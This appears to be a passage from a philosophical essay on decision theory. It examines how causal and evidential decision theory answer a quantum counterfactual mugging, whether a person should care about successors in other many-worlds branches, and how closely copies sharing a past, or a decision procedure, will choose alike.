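If the predictor wrote its forecast down before the toss, Ana-down might find and read it. Suppose the forecast is that she will pay. The heads branch is then worth a weighted $5,000 whatever she does, so paying is worth $4,950 and refusing $5,000, and EDT now recommends refusing. It also recommends refusing if the forecast is that she won't pay, since paying is then worth −$50 and refusing $0. An EDT agent who always reads the forecast therefore always refuses, and a good predictor will have foreseen this and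 given Ana-up nothing. As with Drescher's transparent boxes, she would do better to avoid looking. If the predictor makes its forecast only in the heads branch, there is no forecast for Ana-down to find.

### How much the other branch has to count

The two branches needn't have equal weights. If the heads branch has weight w and the predictor is perfect, EDT recommends paying when w × $10,000 is more than (1 − w) × $100, so w must be above about 1%. With weights of 0.36 for heads and 0.64 for tails, paying has a weighted value of $3,600 − $64 = $3,536. In Nesov's version, the heads branches have only a negligible share of the total weight, so even an EDT agent that cares about all branches refuses to pay. If that share were one in a million, the weighted prize would be one cent and the weighted cost of paying would be just under $100.

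EDT can recommend paying even if Ana-down cares much less about Ana-up than about herself. With equal weights and a perfect predictor, it recommends paying as long as she values a dollar for Ana-up more than one cent for herself.

She doesn't even need to believe in many worlds. Suppose that, having seen tails, she gives the interpretation a probability of m. If it's false, there is only the tails outcome, which has a weight of one, and paying simply costs her $100. With a perfect predictor, paying is worth

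m × 4,950 − (1 − m) × 100,

which is positive if m is above about 2%. So an EDT agent with all-branch values could think many-worlds is probably wrong and still pay.

These results depend on counting branches in proportion to their weights. Finkelstein describes other ways of caring about one's successors, which he considers rational. His Egalitarian wants her successors to fare as equally as possible, at least when two gambles have the same weighted average. She would prefer a gamble that gives them $2 and $3 to one that gives them $1 and $4. If the predictor cut its prize to $100, a policy of paying would gain Ana-up $100 and lose Ana-down $100, while under a policy of refusing neither would gain or lose anything. The weighted average is zero either way, so the Egalitarian would refuse, while an agent with all-branch values as defined here would be indifferent.

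Finkelstein's Optimist considers only the largest reward that any of her successors gets. Before the toss, she would choose a policy of paying even if the heads branch had a weight of one in a million and Ana-down had to pay her life savings. So caring about other branches doesn't by itself determine how much an agent should be willing to pay.

### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes a quantum coin with equal weights and a perfect predictor. "One world" means the measurement collapses the state, so nobody sees heads. The dollar amounts show how much better the recommended act is than the alternative.

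| Theory | Values | One world | Many worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Own-branch | Refuse, by $100 | Refuse, by $100 |
| CDT | All-branch | Refuse, by $100 | Refuse, by a weighted $50 |
| EDT | Own-branch | Refuse, by $100 | Refuse, by $100 |
| EDT | All-branch | Refuse, by $100 | Pay, by a weighted $4,950 |

CDT and EDT recommend different acts here only if the other branch is real and Ana-down cares what happens in it. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, they differ even in a single world, for an agent who wants money only for herself. The reply in the forum thread was therefore right that CDT never recommends paying, while EDT with all-branch values recommends it only if the agent gives many-worlds some credence. The wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* gives the same answers as the one-world column and adds that updateless decision theory, which has the agent follow the best policy instead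 of choosing the best act, recommends paying in one world too.

An EDT agent with all-branch values is also reflectively consistent in the quantum mugging, provided she doesn't read the forecast. She values the policy of paying at 4,950 before the toss and the act of paying at 4,950 after it, so she has no reason to wish she followed a different theory.

Before the toss and the forecast, the other agents in the many-worlds column would all have wanted to become people who pay. An agent with own-branch values changes her mind because she now cares about only one branch. A CDT agent with all-branch values cares about the same things before and after the toss, but she changes her mind because she can no longer influence the forecast. Caring about all branches halves the margin by which she prefers refusing, but it doesn't remove the inconsistency.

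### If the coin is a digit of pi

Now suppose the predictor uses a logical coin. It looks up the millionth digit of pi, finds that it is odd, and asks Ana for $100. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have given her $10,000, provided it had predicted that she would pay if the digit was odd.

No branch contains an Ana who collected the prize, so the prize has zero weight even if she values outcomes in every branch. Under both EDT and CDT, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0, whatever Ana thinks about many-worlds.

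This is awkward for the EDT agent who pays when the coin is quantum. Before she knew the digit, she would have thought odd and even equally likely and valued the policy of paying at +4,950, the same as with the quantum coin. Yet she follows the policy when the coin is quantum and abandons it when the outcome depends on the digit. She therefore avoids reflective inconsistency only when a second successor physically exists.

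A quantum device can restore the second successor even when the predictor uses pi, by picking which digit to look up. The predictor will then find an odd digit in some branches and an even one in others. An EDT agent with all-branch values should again be willing to pay, although the digit she has been shown couldn't have been different.

In the comments on Wei Dai's post *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*, one participant says they don't care what happens in mathematically possible structures other than the actual world. Someone replies that this shouldn't become a general moral principle, because a person who expects to face counterfactual muggings would want her future self to care. A physical coin is enough for this argument, and the replier calls the version with a mathematical coin "trickier".

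Ana might be able to work out the digit herself, which complicates the problem. Suppose the predictor asks for money if a certain binary digit of pi is 0 and gives the prize if it is 1. A participant in the same discussion suggests that an agent could calculate the digit and pay only if it is 1. Ana would then seem to win either way. If the digit is 0, she keeps her $100. If it is 1, the predictor's model of her will calculate that it is 1 and pay, so she will get the $10,000.

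Another participant objects that the predictor forecasts what she would do if the digit were 0, not what she would do given the true digit. She would refuse if it were 0, so she gets no prize.

But it isn't obvious how the predictor should work this out. With a quantum coin, it can show a model of Ana a coin that has landed tails, which does happen to people with her past. With a digit that is really 1, it could tell the model that the digit is 0, which would be enough if the model couldn't check. If the model can check, the predictor has to change the model's arithmetic so that the calculation gives 0. No consistent arithmetic gives that result, so there's no single correct way to make the change. The model's choice may depend on how much of its other mathematical knowledge the predictor changes.

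*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a variant, due to Wei Dai, in which the agent can calculate the digit once she receives the offer but must choose her decision algorithm beforehand. The post suggests that if she considers odd and even equally likely when she chooses, she will probably want an algorithm that still pays when she later sees a proof of what the digit is. This is more demanding than paying in the quantum mugging is for an agent with all-branch values. Ana-down can be certain that her coin landed tails and still think that someone is $10,000 richer because Ana was the sort of person who pays, whereas an agent who has proved that the digit is odd knows that nobody is richer for her willingness to pay.

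A formal version of the problem avoids this difficulty by stipulating that the agent cares equally about two worlds, each represented by a small computer program. In the first world, she decides whether to give the predictor $10. In the second, she decides nothing, and the predictor gives her $100 if she would pay in the first. Because she cares equally about both worlds, she adds up the money she gets in each. Paying brings her −$10 + $100 = $90 and refusing brings her nothing, so paying is the better policy. But this simply assumes that she should care exactly as much about a world she may be able to prove impossible as about the real one.

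Assuming equal weights can also change the answer. Suppose the coin is the first digit of an enormous power of two. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $10, and if it's odd, the predictor gives $9 to anyone who would have paid. With equal weights, paying is worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 10 = −$0.50, so the agent should refuse. But first digits of powers of two follow Benford's law, under which low digits are more common than high ones, and only about 39.1% are even. With those weights, paying is worth 0.609 × 9 − 0.391 × 10, or about $1.57, so the agent should pay.

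The agent can compute the weights from the amplitudes if the coin is quantum, and seeing how it landed doesn't change them. For a logical coin, she can get weights only from what it was reasonable to believe before she knew the digit, and she needs a reason to keep using them afterward.

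## Should outcomes in another branch count?

In the quantum mugging, the only agent who paid was one who followed EDT and counted Ana-up's money as well as her own. Whether Ana-down should count Ana-up's money is a question about her values. Philosophers of physics have written a good deal about how much a person should care about each branch, because they hope the answer will explain why branch weights behave like probabilities. But they nearly always consider a person before the measurement, when both branches lie in her future. Ana-down has to decide after the split how much to care about a branch that will never be part of her future.

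### Caring about successors

In *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), an unpublished paper that he warns readers not to assume he still endorses, Wallace describes two attitudes someone might take to an approaching split. She might feel uncertain, as though only one result would happen to her and she didn't know which. Or she might be sure that she will have several descendants, and act for their benefit for the same reason that other people act for the benefit of their one future self. If a bet makes one descendant richer and another poorer, she has to decide how much priority to give each.

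Saunders argued in 1998 that Ana should expect to see one result without knowing which, by ruling out the alternatives. She can't expect oblivion, since two people will leave the laboratory remembering her life, and she can't expect to see both results, since nobody will see both. Greaves replies that Ana can expect to see "up" and also expect to see "down" without expecting to see them together, so she has nothing to be uncertain about.

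Greaves therefore treats branch weight as a "caring measure", meaning the degree to which a rational person cares about each of her future successors. In her example, someone, here called Ana, must decide whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If she signs, the successor who sees "up" has to eat olives, which she hates (−1), and the successor who sees "down" gets chocolate (+1). If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything (0). With weights of 0.36 for "up" and 0.64 for "down", signing is worth 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 and not signing is worth 0, so she should sign. A gambler in a single world would do the same calculation with probabilities, but for Greaves the 0.64 measures how much Ana cares about a successor who is certain to exist.

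The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rationality requires an agent to care about branches in proportion to their weight, and Wallace has developed the argument since. Wallace's paper illustrates the basic idea with a simplified universe that splits in two, with an atom decaying in one branch but not the other. One bet pays $1,000 if the atom decays, and another pays $1,000 if it doesn't. A machine then erases every trace of the decay and of which bet the agent took. Either bet therefore leads to the same final situation, with the money in one branch and not in the other. If the agent cares only about how things end up, he must be indifferent between the bets, so he must care equally about the two branches.

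In quantum mechanics, this works directly only if the branches have equal weight, since otherwise the two bets put the money in branches of different weights. If the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, the experimenter can link the electron to a second system so that the heavier branch divides into two branches of 1/3 each. Ana should then care equally about all three branches, two of which came from the heavier one. To apply this result to a measurement made without the second system, Deutsch and Wallace have to assume that a rational agent doesn't mind how the experimenter carries it out.

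Greaves doesn't think this assumption is obvious enough to start from. Someone who wanted to treat all her successors equally would mind which procedure was used, because one seems to give her two successors and the other three. But there is no definite number of successors, so she can't apply her rule. Greaves concludes that caring by weight is more or less a basic principle, supported by the lack of any sensible rival. She compares it with ordinary self-interest. If somebody asks why Ana should care about the future person who will have her memories, the only answer may be that this is what self-interest is.

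### Can branch weights tell anyone how much to care?

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that rationality constrains only how people pursue what they care about. If many-worlds is true, the whole array of branches is real, so a person can have preferences about the array itself. She might want no successor to suffer badly for the modest benefit of others, even if that would increase the weighted sum. Price compares this to a parent choosing between leaving $1,000 to each of seven children and leaving $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many people would think it unjust.

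Greaves answered at a 2007 conference that all the recipients in a branching world are the agent herself, which makes her choice more like a gamble than like dividing an estate. Price replies that decision theory needs no self beyond the one making the choice, since people on their deathbeds make rational decisions about a future they won't see. If Ana's successors matter to her, the theory doesn't need to settle whether they count as her.

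Price also asks why low weight should make a successor matter less. In a single world, Ana can mostly ignore an unlikely disaster because she is confident that nobody will suffer it. In many worlds somebody does suffer it, and the branch's low weight doesn't make the pain less real. The philosopher David Papineau had argued in 1996 that it is unfair to demand a reason for following the weights, because nobody has explained why people in a single world should be guided by probabilities either. Price thinks there is nothing to explain in that case, since a probability is a guide to acting when one doesn't know what will happen. In many worlds Ana does know what will happen, so she needs some other reason to follow the weights.

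In *One world versus many*, the physicist Kent (2009) uses imaginary universes to argue that a branch can have a weight without that weight measuring how much the branch matters. In one example, the universe splits whenever somebody presses a red button, and the beings who run it write a number in the sky of each new universe, visible to the inhabitants but out of their reach. The numbers add up to one, as branch weights do, but nothing else in the physics depends on them. It would be silly to care more about the people under the larger number. In another example, the inhabitants would like to value all successor universes equally but can't find out how many there will be, and the only rule they can apply consistently is to value each universe in proportion to its number. Kent says this still gives them no good reason to think the numbers measure importance. If he is right, the lack of a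 workable alternative gives less support than Greaves hopes to caring about branches in proportion to their weight.

Kent also lists several ways of trading off successors against one another, and he considers all of them coherent. The table applies five of them to Ana's choice of policy before the toss in the quantum mugging. It assumes that the predictor is perfect, that heads has a weight of 0.36 and tails 0.64, and that welfare is proportional to money.

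| What Ana goes by | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing | Which she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, by weight | $3,536 | $0 | Pay |
| Worst-off successor | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Median successor, by weight | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| Best-off successor | $10,000 | $0 | Pay |
| A vote among successors, by weight, if each votes for her own interests | 36% of the vote | 64% of the vote | Refuse |

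Kent points out that the result of the vote depends on whether the successors care about versions of themselves in other branches. If each of them cared about both branches in proportion to their weights, they would all vote for paying. So even someone who leaves the decision to her successors has to know whether they care about each other.

Greaves and the philosopher Wayne Myrvold have proposed axioms under which only the first of these approaches is rational, which Kent calls dogma. A partial answer in Greaves's paper is that decision theory for a single world also rules out some consistent preferences, and people accept this when the axioms seem intuitive and give sensible advice. This defends the use of axioms in general, but it won't persuade someone who finds these particular axioms unattractive once every successor is real.

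In *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, Jansson attacks state supervenience, a premise of Wallace's later proof. Under this premise, if each of two acts would leave the world in the same state from either of two starting situations, an agent should rank the acts the same way in both situations. Wallace defends the premise on the grounds that only the final state matters to her. Jansson replies that agents in different situations may have seen different evidence about how to weigh the outcomes, so they could reasonably rank the same pair of final states differently.

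Suppose an agent has measured 1,000 electrons, with equal weights for "plus" and "minus" each time, and has seen "plus" 900 times. If many-worlds is true, someone is certain to see this. She might follow the record and give "plus" nine-tenths of her concern next time. Someone who knows a coin is fair knows the chances, so she shouldn't change her mind after a strange run of heads. But applying the same reasoning to the agent assumes that weights play the part of chances, which Wallace's proof is supposed to show without assuming it.

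The difference could affect whether Ana favors paying. If only 5 of her last 1,000 equal-weight tosses had landed heads, and she used that frequency, she would value the policy of paying at 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −$49.50. She would still value it at $4,950 if she used branch weight.

Wallace can fall back on accepting, as a basic principle, that people should care about their successors in proportion to the weights of their branches, much as people in a single world accept that they should be guided by chances. Jansson doesn't directly argue against this, and it seems reasonable for someone who already finds the principle attractive. But the objections make it hard to maintain that a person who weighs her successors differently is irrational.

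### From a successor to a sibling

Even if Ana cares about her successors in proportion to weight, that doesn't settle how much Ana-down should care about Ana-up. On the view that Ana should feel uncertain, she had to consider the heads branch because she might end up in it, but Ana-down has looked at the coin and knows that she didn't. On Greaves's view, Ana cared about Ana-up as one of her own future selves. But Greaves says that while each successor is a later stage of the earlier person, neither is a later stage of the other. Ana-down's own successors are all in the tails branch.

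There is still a strong argument for Ana-down to keep caring about Ana-up. Before the toss, Ana wanted Ana-up to have the $10,000. Nothing unexpected has happened to Ana-up since then. She has the weight Ana thought she would have, and she would enjoy the money just as much. Ana was also certain that one of her successors would see tails. Ana-down has learned only that she is that successor, and it isn't obvious why this should make Ana-up's welfare worth less.

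Greaves discusses a principle of Wallace's that seems to support this argument. According to this principle, someone who has rationally settled on a strategy for later shouldn't change it if she learns nothing relevant to it in the meantime. If Ana-down judges the strategy of paying by its results in both branches, seeing tails isn't relevant, because she already knew what both results would be. But if she judges it by the results in her own branch, seeing tails is highly relevant. So she can't use the principle to decide which way to judge it.

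In a closely similar thought experiment, Price imagines making a decision that will affect a group of children. He cares about the happiness of all of them, and then learns that he will be reincarnated as one. If he will still care about the whole group after his reincarnation, surviving as one child makes no difference to what he should do now. If he will care only about the child he has become, Price says that he won't have survived "in any sense that matters here". By this standard, an Ana-down who has stopped caring about Ana-up isn't carrying on Ana's project. She isn't necessarily making a mistake, though, because Price also holds that rational people act on what matters to them at the time.

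There is an argument on the other side from ordinary prudence. On Monday, Ana may worry a great deal about a painful dental appointment on Tuesday. By Wednesday she has stopped worrying, although the appointment hurt as much as she expected. Nobody would say her values had changed, because all along she cared about pain that was still ahead of her. If she cared about Ana-up in the same way, as part of what lay ahead, her reason for caring disappears at the split, and she needs no further reason to stop.

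Ana-down's plans and attachments may also give her reasons to favor her own branch. Suppose she has promised to help her brother with his rent. Only she can keep that promise to the brother in the tails branch, and paying the $100 would leave her less to give him. People generally accept that a parent may put her own child before an equally deserving child elsewhere, even though both are real. Ana-down could argue that she may likewise put her own household before its counterpart in the other branch.

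This argument is weak immediately after the toss, however. Ana's affection for her brother formed before the split, when there was only one of him, and both of his successors now have the same claim to it. Ten years later, Ana-down may have a daughter who exists only in the tails branch, and friends and colleagues whom Ana-up has never met. If attachments specific to one branch justify own-branch values, concern for the other branch should fade over the years instead of vanishing when the coin lands. The predictor asks for the $100 within minutes, when Ana-down has hardly any attachments that Ana-up doesn't share.

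This kind of concern can come in degrees. Greaves takes from David Lewis the idea that mental continuity between two stages of a person can have any value from zero to one, with zero for stages of entirely separate people. Ana-up and Ana-down share every stage up to the toss, so their connection may be well above zero even if neither is the other's future. Ana-down also doesn't have to care very much, since under EDT it was enough for her to value a dollar for Ana-up at just over a cent.

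Ana's life has been splitting since she was born, and some of those branches contain terrible things. Even if she cares about all of them, most of the branches that have already split off make no difference to Ana-down's choice. If what happens in a branch has no connection with whether she pays, it adds the same amount to the value of both acts and cancels out. The heads branch doesn't cancel out under EDT, because the predictor there rewards Ana-up according to its forecast. Branches still ahead of her pose a serious practical difficulty, because a single remote one can dominate a weighted sum. In Kent's calculation, a branch with a weight of 10⁻²⁵ and a loss of 10³⁰ units contributes −100,000.

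Whether Ana-down should still care therefore depends largely on why Ana cared. If Ana cared about her successors for their own sake, the split gives Ana-down no good reason to stop. But if Ana cared about them only because they were her future, Ana-down can stop without contradicting those reasons. Decision theory permits both kinds of caring, and I can't be certain from the physics alone which describes people better.

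### When concern shrinks at each split

An agent who cares only about her own branch after each split will disagree with her later selves, and this can happen without a predictor. Wallace reports an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a person could succeed as either a physicist or a musician. She somewhat prefers physics, but she would most like some of her successors to become physicists and others musicians.

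Suppose Ana feels this way and lets a quantum coin with equal weights decide. Ana-up will study physics and Ana-down will study music. Let a career in physics be worth 10 to whoever has it and a career in music 8, and let Ana place an extra value of 3 on having one of each. Before the toss, she values the possible results as follows:

- One physicist and one musician: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 + 3 = 12.
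- Two physicists: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.

So Ana wants Ana-down to study music. If Ana-down now cares only about her own branch, she values physics at 10 and music at 8, so she switches to physics. Ana can foresee this, and before the toss she would give up anything worth less than 2 to commit Ana-down to music. If Ana-down kept Ana's values, she would value music at 12 and physics at 10, and would willingly stay with music.

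CDT and EDT agree at every stage of this example. Ana-up will study physics in any case, because physics is both the plan and the career she prefers. Ana-down's choice therefore neither affects Ana-up's career nor gives evidence about it. The conflict comes entirely from the change in what Ana-down cares about.

Wallace isn't convinced by Elga's example. He suggests that a person who wants variety may value the way the choice came about, as when someone tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets the last piece of chocolate. If the person forgot how the choice came about, Wallace says, he would go back to physics whenever he was about to become a musician. That is true of someone who judges his career by his own branch, but someone who still wanted some version of himself to be a musician, and knew that the others were physicists, would have a reason to stay with music.

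The extra value of 3 matters because it depends on both branches together. Without it, the total would be a weighted sum, as in the earlier definition of all-branch values, and Ana-down could change only her own part. She would then make the same career choice whether or not she cared about Ana-up. Ceasing to care about Ana-up would change her choices only if something else, such as a predictor, connected the branches.

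The quantum mugging has that connection. An EDT agent who keeps her all-branch values pays after the toss, as she had hoped she would. An EDT agent whose concern narrows to her own branch refuses, so before the toss and the forecast she would spend up to $4,950 to commit herself to paying. The two agents differ only in whether their values change.

An agent of the second sort wants to bind herself again before each new split. Suppose the predictor will play the game twice, with a new quantum coin each time. Before the first toss, a policy of paying in both games is worth $9,900 to Ana. If the first coin lands tails and she hasn't committed herself, she refuses to pay. But she would spend up to $4,950 to commit herself to paying in the second game, because both results of the second toss are still in her future. If the second coin also lands tails, she will regret the commitment. Her rule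 is always to care about the branches ahead of her, but each toss leaves fewer of the original branches ahead.

Changing values can't explain every case in which an agent wishes she could bind her later self. A CDT agent who cares about both branches throughout still refuses to pay, because her payment comes too late to affect the forecast. The later self may want something different, or she may want the same thing but have different means of getting it. Giving her stable values would solve only the first problem.

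### Should the choice depend on the interpretation?

Ana could not realistically test whether Ana-up exists, so it may seem strange that she should hand over $100 if many-worlds is true and keep it if measurements collapse the state.

For choices made before a split, caring about each branch in proportion to its weight avoids any such dependence. Ana signs the form about the olives and chocolate for the same numerical reason whether 0.64 is a probability or a degree of concern. After the split, the two pictures differ, because only in many worlds is there still somebody in the heads branch to care about.

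Price gives an example in which another person's existence plainly matters. A shark bites off his leg, and a clinic offers to copy his remaining leg and attach the copy. He accepts a small risk of ending up with no legs. Then he discovers that the clinic actually copies the whole patient and takes a leg from the copy, who wakes up legless in another ward. Price is much less happy with this arrangement, because there is now a legless man to feel sorry for, where before there was only a possibility that didn't come about. He reports that it wouldn't help to learn that the other ward was in a branch of very low weight.

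His more general point seems right, even if one does not share his indifference to weight. People often change their plans when they learn that someone exists who will be harmed or helped by them. A captain who wants to test a gun on an island should care whether anyone lives there, even if she has no way of finding out. Kent likewise argues that a strategy can be rational if there are many worlds but peculiar if there is only one. For example, if there are many worlds, someone who cares most about her best-off successor knows that this successor will actually exist.

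An agent with own-branch values can ignore the issue, since she refuses to pay under either interpretation. This simplifies her choices, but that is a poor reason to adopt those values, just as it would be a poor reason for the captain to stop caring about islanders.

Ana-down's confidence in many-worlds does matter if she has all-branch values, and Kent thinks it should be low. One of his arguments is that a reason to care more about a branch need not be a reason to expect to find oneself in it. He imagines a universe that splits into a "0" branch and a "1" branch at each press of a button, where people in the "0" branch feel everything three times as intensely. One should arguably give the "0" branch three-quarters of one's concern. Yet after many presses, most branches contain roughly equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the three-quarters figure doesn't explain what most inhabitants see.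 Kent concludes that even a successful argument for caring about branches in proportion to their weight wouldn't show why experiments support many-worlds. Greaves had conjectured that it would, but admitted she had no conclusive defense of this.

Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011), in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, reply to a different part of Kent's argument, his account of how a single-world theory could do without fundamental probabilities. They argue that this account has its own conceptual problems and that some of his worries about many-worlds apply equally to a single world.

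Ana-down can agree with Kent and still have a reason to pay. If she cares about Ana-up as much as herself, EDT recommends paying as long as she gives many-worlds a probability above about 2%. If she values a dollar for Ana-up as much as ten cents for herself, paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 450 if many-worlds is true and −100 if it's false. EDT then recommends paying only if she gives many-worlds a probability above about 18%.

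## Will the copy in the other branch choose as I do?

EDT recommended paying in the quantum mugging only because Ana-down's payment was good evidence of the predictor's forecast. If her payment had been no evidence of the forecast, she would have kept her $100 however much she cared about Ana-up. Two people with the same past seem likely to choose alike, but how likely depends on what has happened to them since and on what kind of choice they face. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an extreme case in which two agents with the same past can't choose differently.

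### Twins who can't choose differently

Carlsmith's agent is a computer program that wants money only for itself. Somebody makes an exact copy of the program, runs the two far apart, and gives them identical inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard and markers. Each twin can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Both twins are deterministic, so they always make the same choice. The table shows what one twin receives.

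| | The other twin sends | The other twin takes |
|---|---|---|
| Send $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other twin in place of the predictor. A CDT agent uses the same probability that the other twin will send when it evaluates either option. If that probability is 1%, sending is worth $10,000 and taking is worth $11,000, so CDT recommends taking. Under EDT, sending is worth $1,000,000 and taking is worth $1,000, because the other twin is certain to make the same choice, so EDT recommends sending.

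Carlsmith objects that the agent shouldn't expect $10,000 if it sends the money. If it sends, so does its twin, so the outcomes worth $0 and $1,001,000 can't happen. He imagines offering the agent ten million dollars to make its whiteboard and its twin's show different words. However whimsically the agent picks its words, its twin picks the same ones, so the agent never collects. In this sense, he says, the agent can control what appears on a whiteboard light-years away, although no signal passes between the rooms.

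A causal theorist can agree about what will happen and still recommend taking the $1,000, for the same reason they recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz lists the prisoner's dilemma with a twin among the cases in which functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose in place of CDT and EDT, gives "insane recommendations". Carlsmith instead thinks it is crazy to refuse to cooperate with the twin. Causal theorists complain that the predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, but that complaint is harder to make here because there is no predictor.

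### From twins to successors

Ana's successors are most like Carlsmith's twins just before they look at the coin. Nate Soares, in a reply to Carlsmith, imagines someone who has covered a quantum coin with her hand. If Ana did this, both successors would have the same memories and evidence, even if the air around the coin had already separated the branches. If the predictor asked them both for money at this point, they would very probably give the same answer.

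Once the copies look, one sees heads and the other tails, so they are no longer identical. Carlsmith considers how different two twins could be and still choose alike. Suppose the copying process makes small errors, or one twin gets a blue hat and the other a red one. They may no longer write the same words on their whiteboards, but they will probably still make the same choice about the money. He thinks this could hold even if someone changed the second twin's goals, so that one wanted money to build utopias and the other wanted it to make paperclips, since both can still reason in the same way about how to get it.

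Other differences bear directly on the choice. Suppose a light comes on in one room to show that the other twin has already chosen, but not what they chose. Some people who would have sent the money with the light off would now think they could no longer affect the other's choice, and take the $1,000. So one twin's choice with the light on may be poor evidence of what the other chose with it off.

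Seeing heads instead of tails could be like the hat or like the light. If the predictor asked both successors for $100 on the same terms, the result of the toss would be little more than a label. In the quantum mugging, however, only Ana-down has to choose, so Ana-up has no decision that could match hers. The relevant match is between Ana-down's choice and the predictor's forecast.

The successors also become less alike over time. According to *MWI, copies and probability*, nearly all of a person's copies are virtually identical to her for about a day, even going to bed at the same time, but after decades they have different jobs and probably different partners. The estimate of a day is a guess, and a coin toss that makes one of them $10,000 richer would presumably shorten it. Whether they choose alike also depends on the decision. Ana-up and Ana-down might order different dinners that evening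 and still agree twenty years later about whether to pay predictors.

For the same reason, it's a mistake to judge the correlation by how the copies behave when nothing is at stake. Carlsmith points out that two slightly different twins practicing with play money would soon diverge. One might base its choice on the number of letters in a sentence it had just made up, and the other would make up a different sentence. But a twin with a million dollars at stake has a reason to think the problem through, and might reach the same conclusion as its twin. Similarly, even if Ana-down and Ana-up would doodle different pictures, Ana-down's decision about a real $100 may still be evidence of the forecast.

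### When the choice itself splits

Ana-down's decision might depend on a quantum event, either another quantum coin toss or a tiny event in her brain. A commenter on *Another problem with CDT, involving Bell's Theorem* similarly argues that if many-worlds is true and someone turns a polarizing filter to a random angle, the angle either comes from quantum randomness or was predetermined. Nobody knows how often quantum events determine deliberate human decisions. When they do, some of Ana-down's successors pay and others refuse, and the same would be true of Ana-up if she had to choose. Ana-down's and Ana-up's choices then can't match one for one, although the proportions of their successors who pay can.

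Even when two copies are likely to choose alike, one's choice may not be evidence about the other's. Suppose the predictor asks both Anas for money, and each decides by a process that leads to payment in branches with 80% of the weight. If we pick one later successor of each, in proportion to weight, the probability that they made the same choice is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But if Ana-down already knows the 80% figure, she learns nothing new about Ana-up from finding that she herself has paid, because payment has 80% of the weight on Ana-up's side whether Ana-down's successor pays or refuses.

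Suppose instead that she doesn't know the proportion, and thinks it equally likely that people with her past pay in 90% of cases or in 10%. If she then finds herself paying, she should be 90% confident that the higher figure is right, and the probability that Ana-up pays too is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she finds herself refusing, that probability is only 0.18. Her choice is now strong evidence about Ana-up's, because it is evidence of how often people with their shared past pay.

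Carlsmith's twins could decide by a pseudorandom number and still match, since the same program with the same starting number gives the same result. Separate quantum coins would break the match. If each twin tossed one and sent the money on heads, the four combinations of choices would have equal weight, and each twin's weighted average would be

(1,000,000 + 0 + 1,001,000 + 1,000) ÷ 4 = $500,500.

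Under EDT, each twin should send the money without tossing a coin, since that brings in $1,000,000.

Ana-up and Ana-down resemble each other because they share a past, and they can't meet to compare notes. The correlation between entangled particles is different, because it is too strong for instructions from a shared past to explain, and the results occur within a single branch, where people can compare them. It also figures in the debate about CDT. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, describes a game played by Alice in Amsterdam and Charlie in Brisbane. Each has a row of numbered boxes and presses a red or a green button on every box, which releases a marble marked +1 or −1. The host multiplies the two marks for each pair of boxes with the same number. He averages the products for each combination of buttons, adds the averages for red-red, red-green and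 green-red, and subtracts the average for green-green. If the marks were fixed in advance, independently of which buttons the players would press, the expected total would be at most 2. Entangled particles can bring it to about 2.828. Alice can take $1,000 for certain, or play and win $1,000,000 if the total is above 2.8. Cavalcanti argues that, on some accounts of what causes these correlations, a CDT agent must calculate with the limit of 2 and turn the game down, although almost everyone who plays it wins. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reply that such experiments aren't Newcomb problems, and that a causal theorist should take every lawlike correlation into account, even if no causation lies behind it. Ahmed and Caulton, who use entanglement to argue against CDT, concede that the conflict doesn't arise on any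 version of many-worlds.

### The whole person and the decision procedure

Soares thinks Carlsmith's talk of controlling a distant whiteboard conflates a whole person with her decision procedure, the much smaller part of her that makes a particular choice. Two agents need to share nearly everything to draw the same picture, but they can make the same choice in a simple game if they share only the procedure.

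Soares gives the example of a stag hunt between himself and Carlsmith. In this standard game, each player does best if both hunt stag, but someone who hunts stag alone gets nothing, so hunting hare is safer. Both men would recognize the game, run through the same short calculation and choose stag. Soares says that neither controls the other, and that the calculation controls both. If each instead had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, their pictures would almost certainly differ, because they would depend on personal details the two men don't share. A predictor could likewise foresee that Soares will take one box in Newcomb's problem without being able to foresee his drawing.

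If this is right, a shared history is neither necessary nor sufficient for making the same choice. Two strangers may use the same decision procedure, and so may Ana-up and Ana-down after decades apart. But two copies who separated a minute ago may choose differently if the decision depends on a passing mood and one of them has just lost a coin toss.

The procedure can be large. Soares concedes that when people are still undecided about Newcomb's problem, their choice depends on much more about them, including their personality and whatever arguments they have just heard. Ana had never heard of the mugging before the coin landed, so she is probably in this position. Her shared past with Ana-up therefore makes them more likely to choose alike than two strangers would be, but small differences between them could also have more influence.

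Carlsmith is only partly persuaded. He identifies with his whole self, so if a squid-like creature ten light-years away shared his decision procedure, he would still seem to himself to be controlling something other than himself. He suspects that he and Soares would soon be arguing about how best to use the word "control". Who is right doesn't matter for EDT, as long as one choice is good evidence of the other.

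Drescher accepts that two people can share an abstract computation but resists identifying himself with it. In a prisoner's dilemma between him and Yudkowsky, each wants points for himself, while the computation they share is neutral between them. He would rather start from who he is and conclude that if he cooperates, Yudkowsky will too. Likewise, sharing a way of deciding with Ana-up does not by itself give Ana a reason to want Ana-up to be rich.

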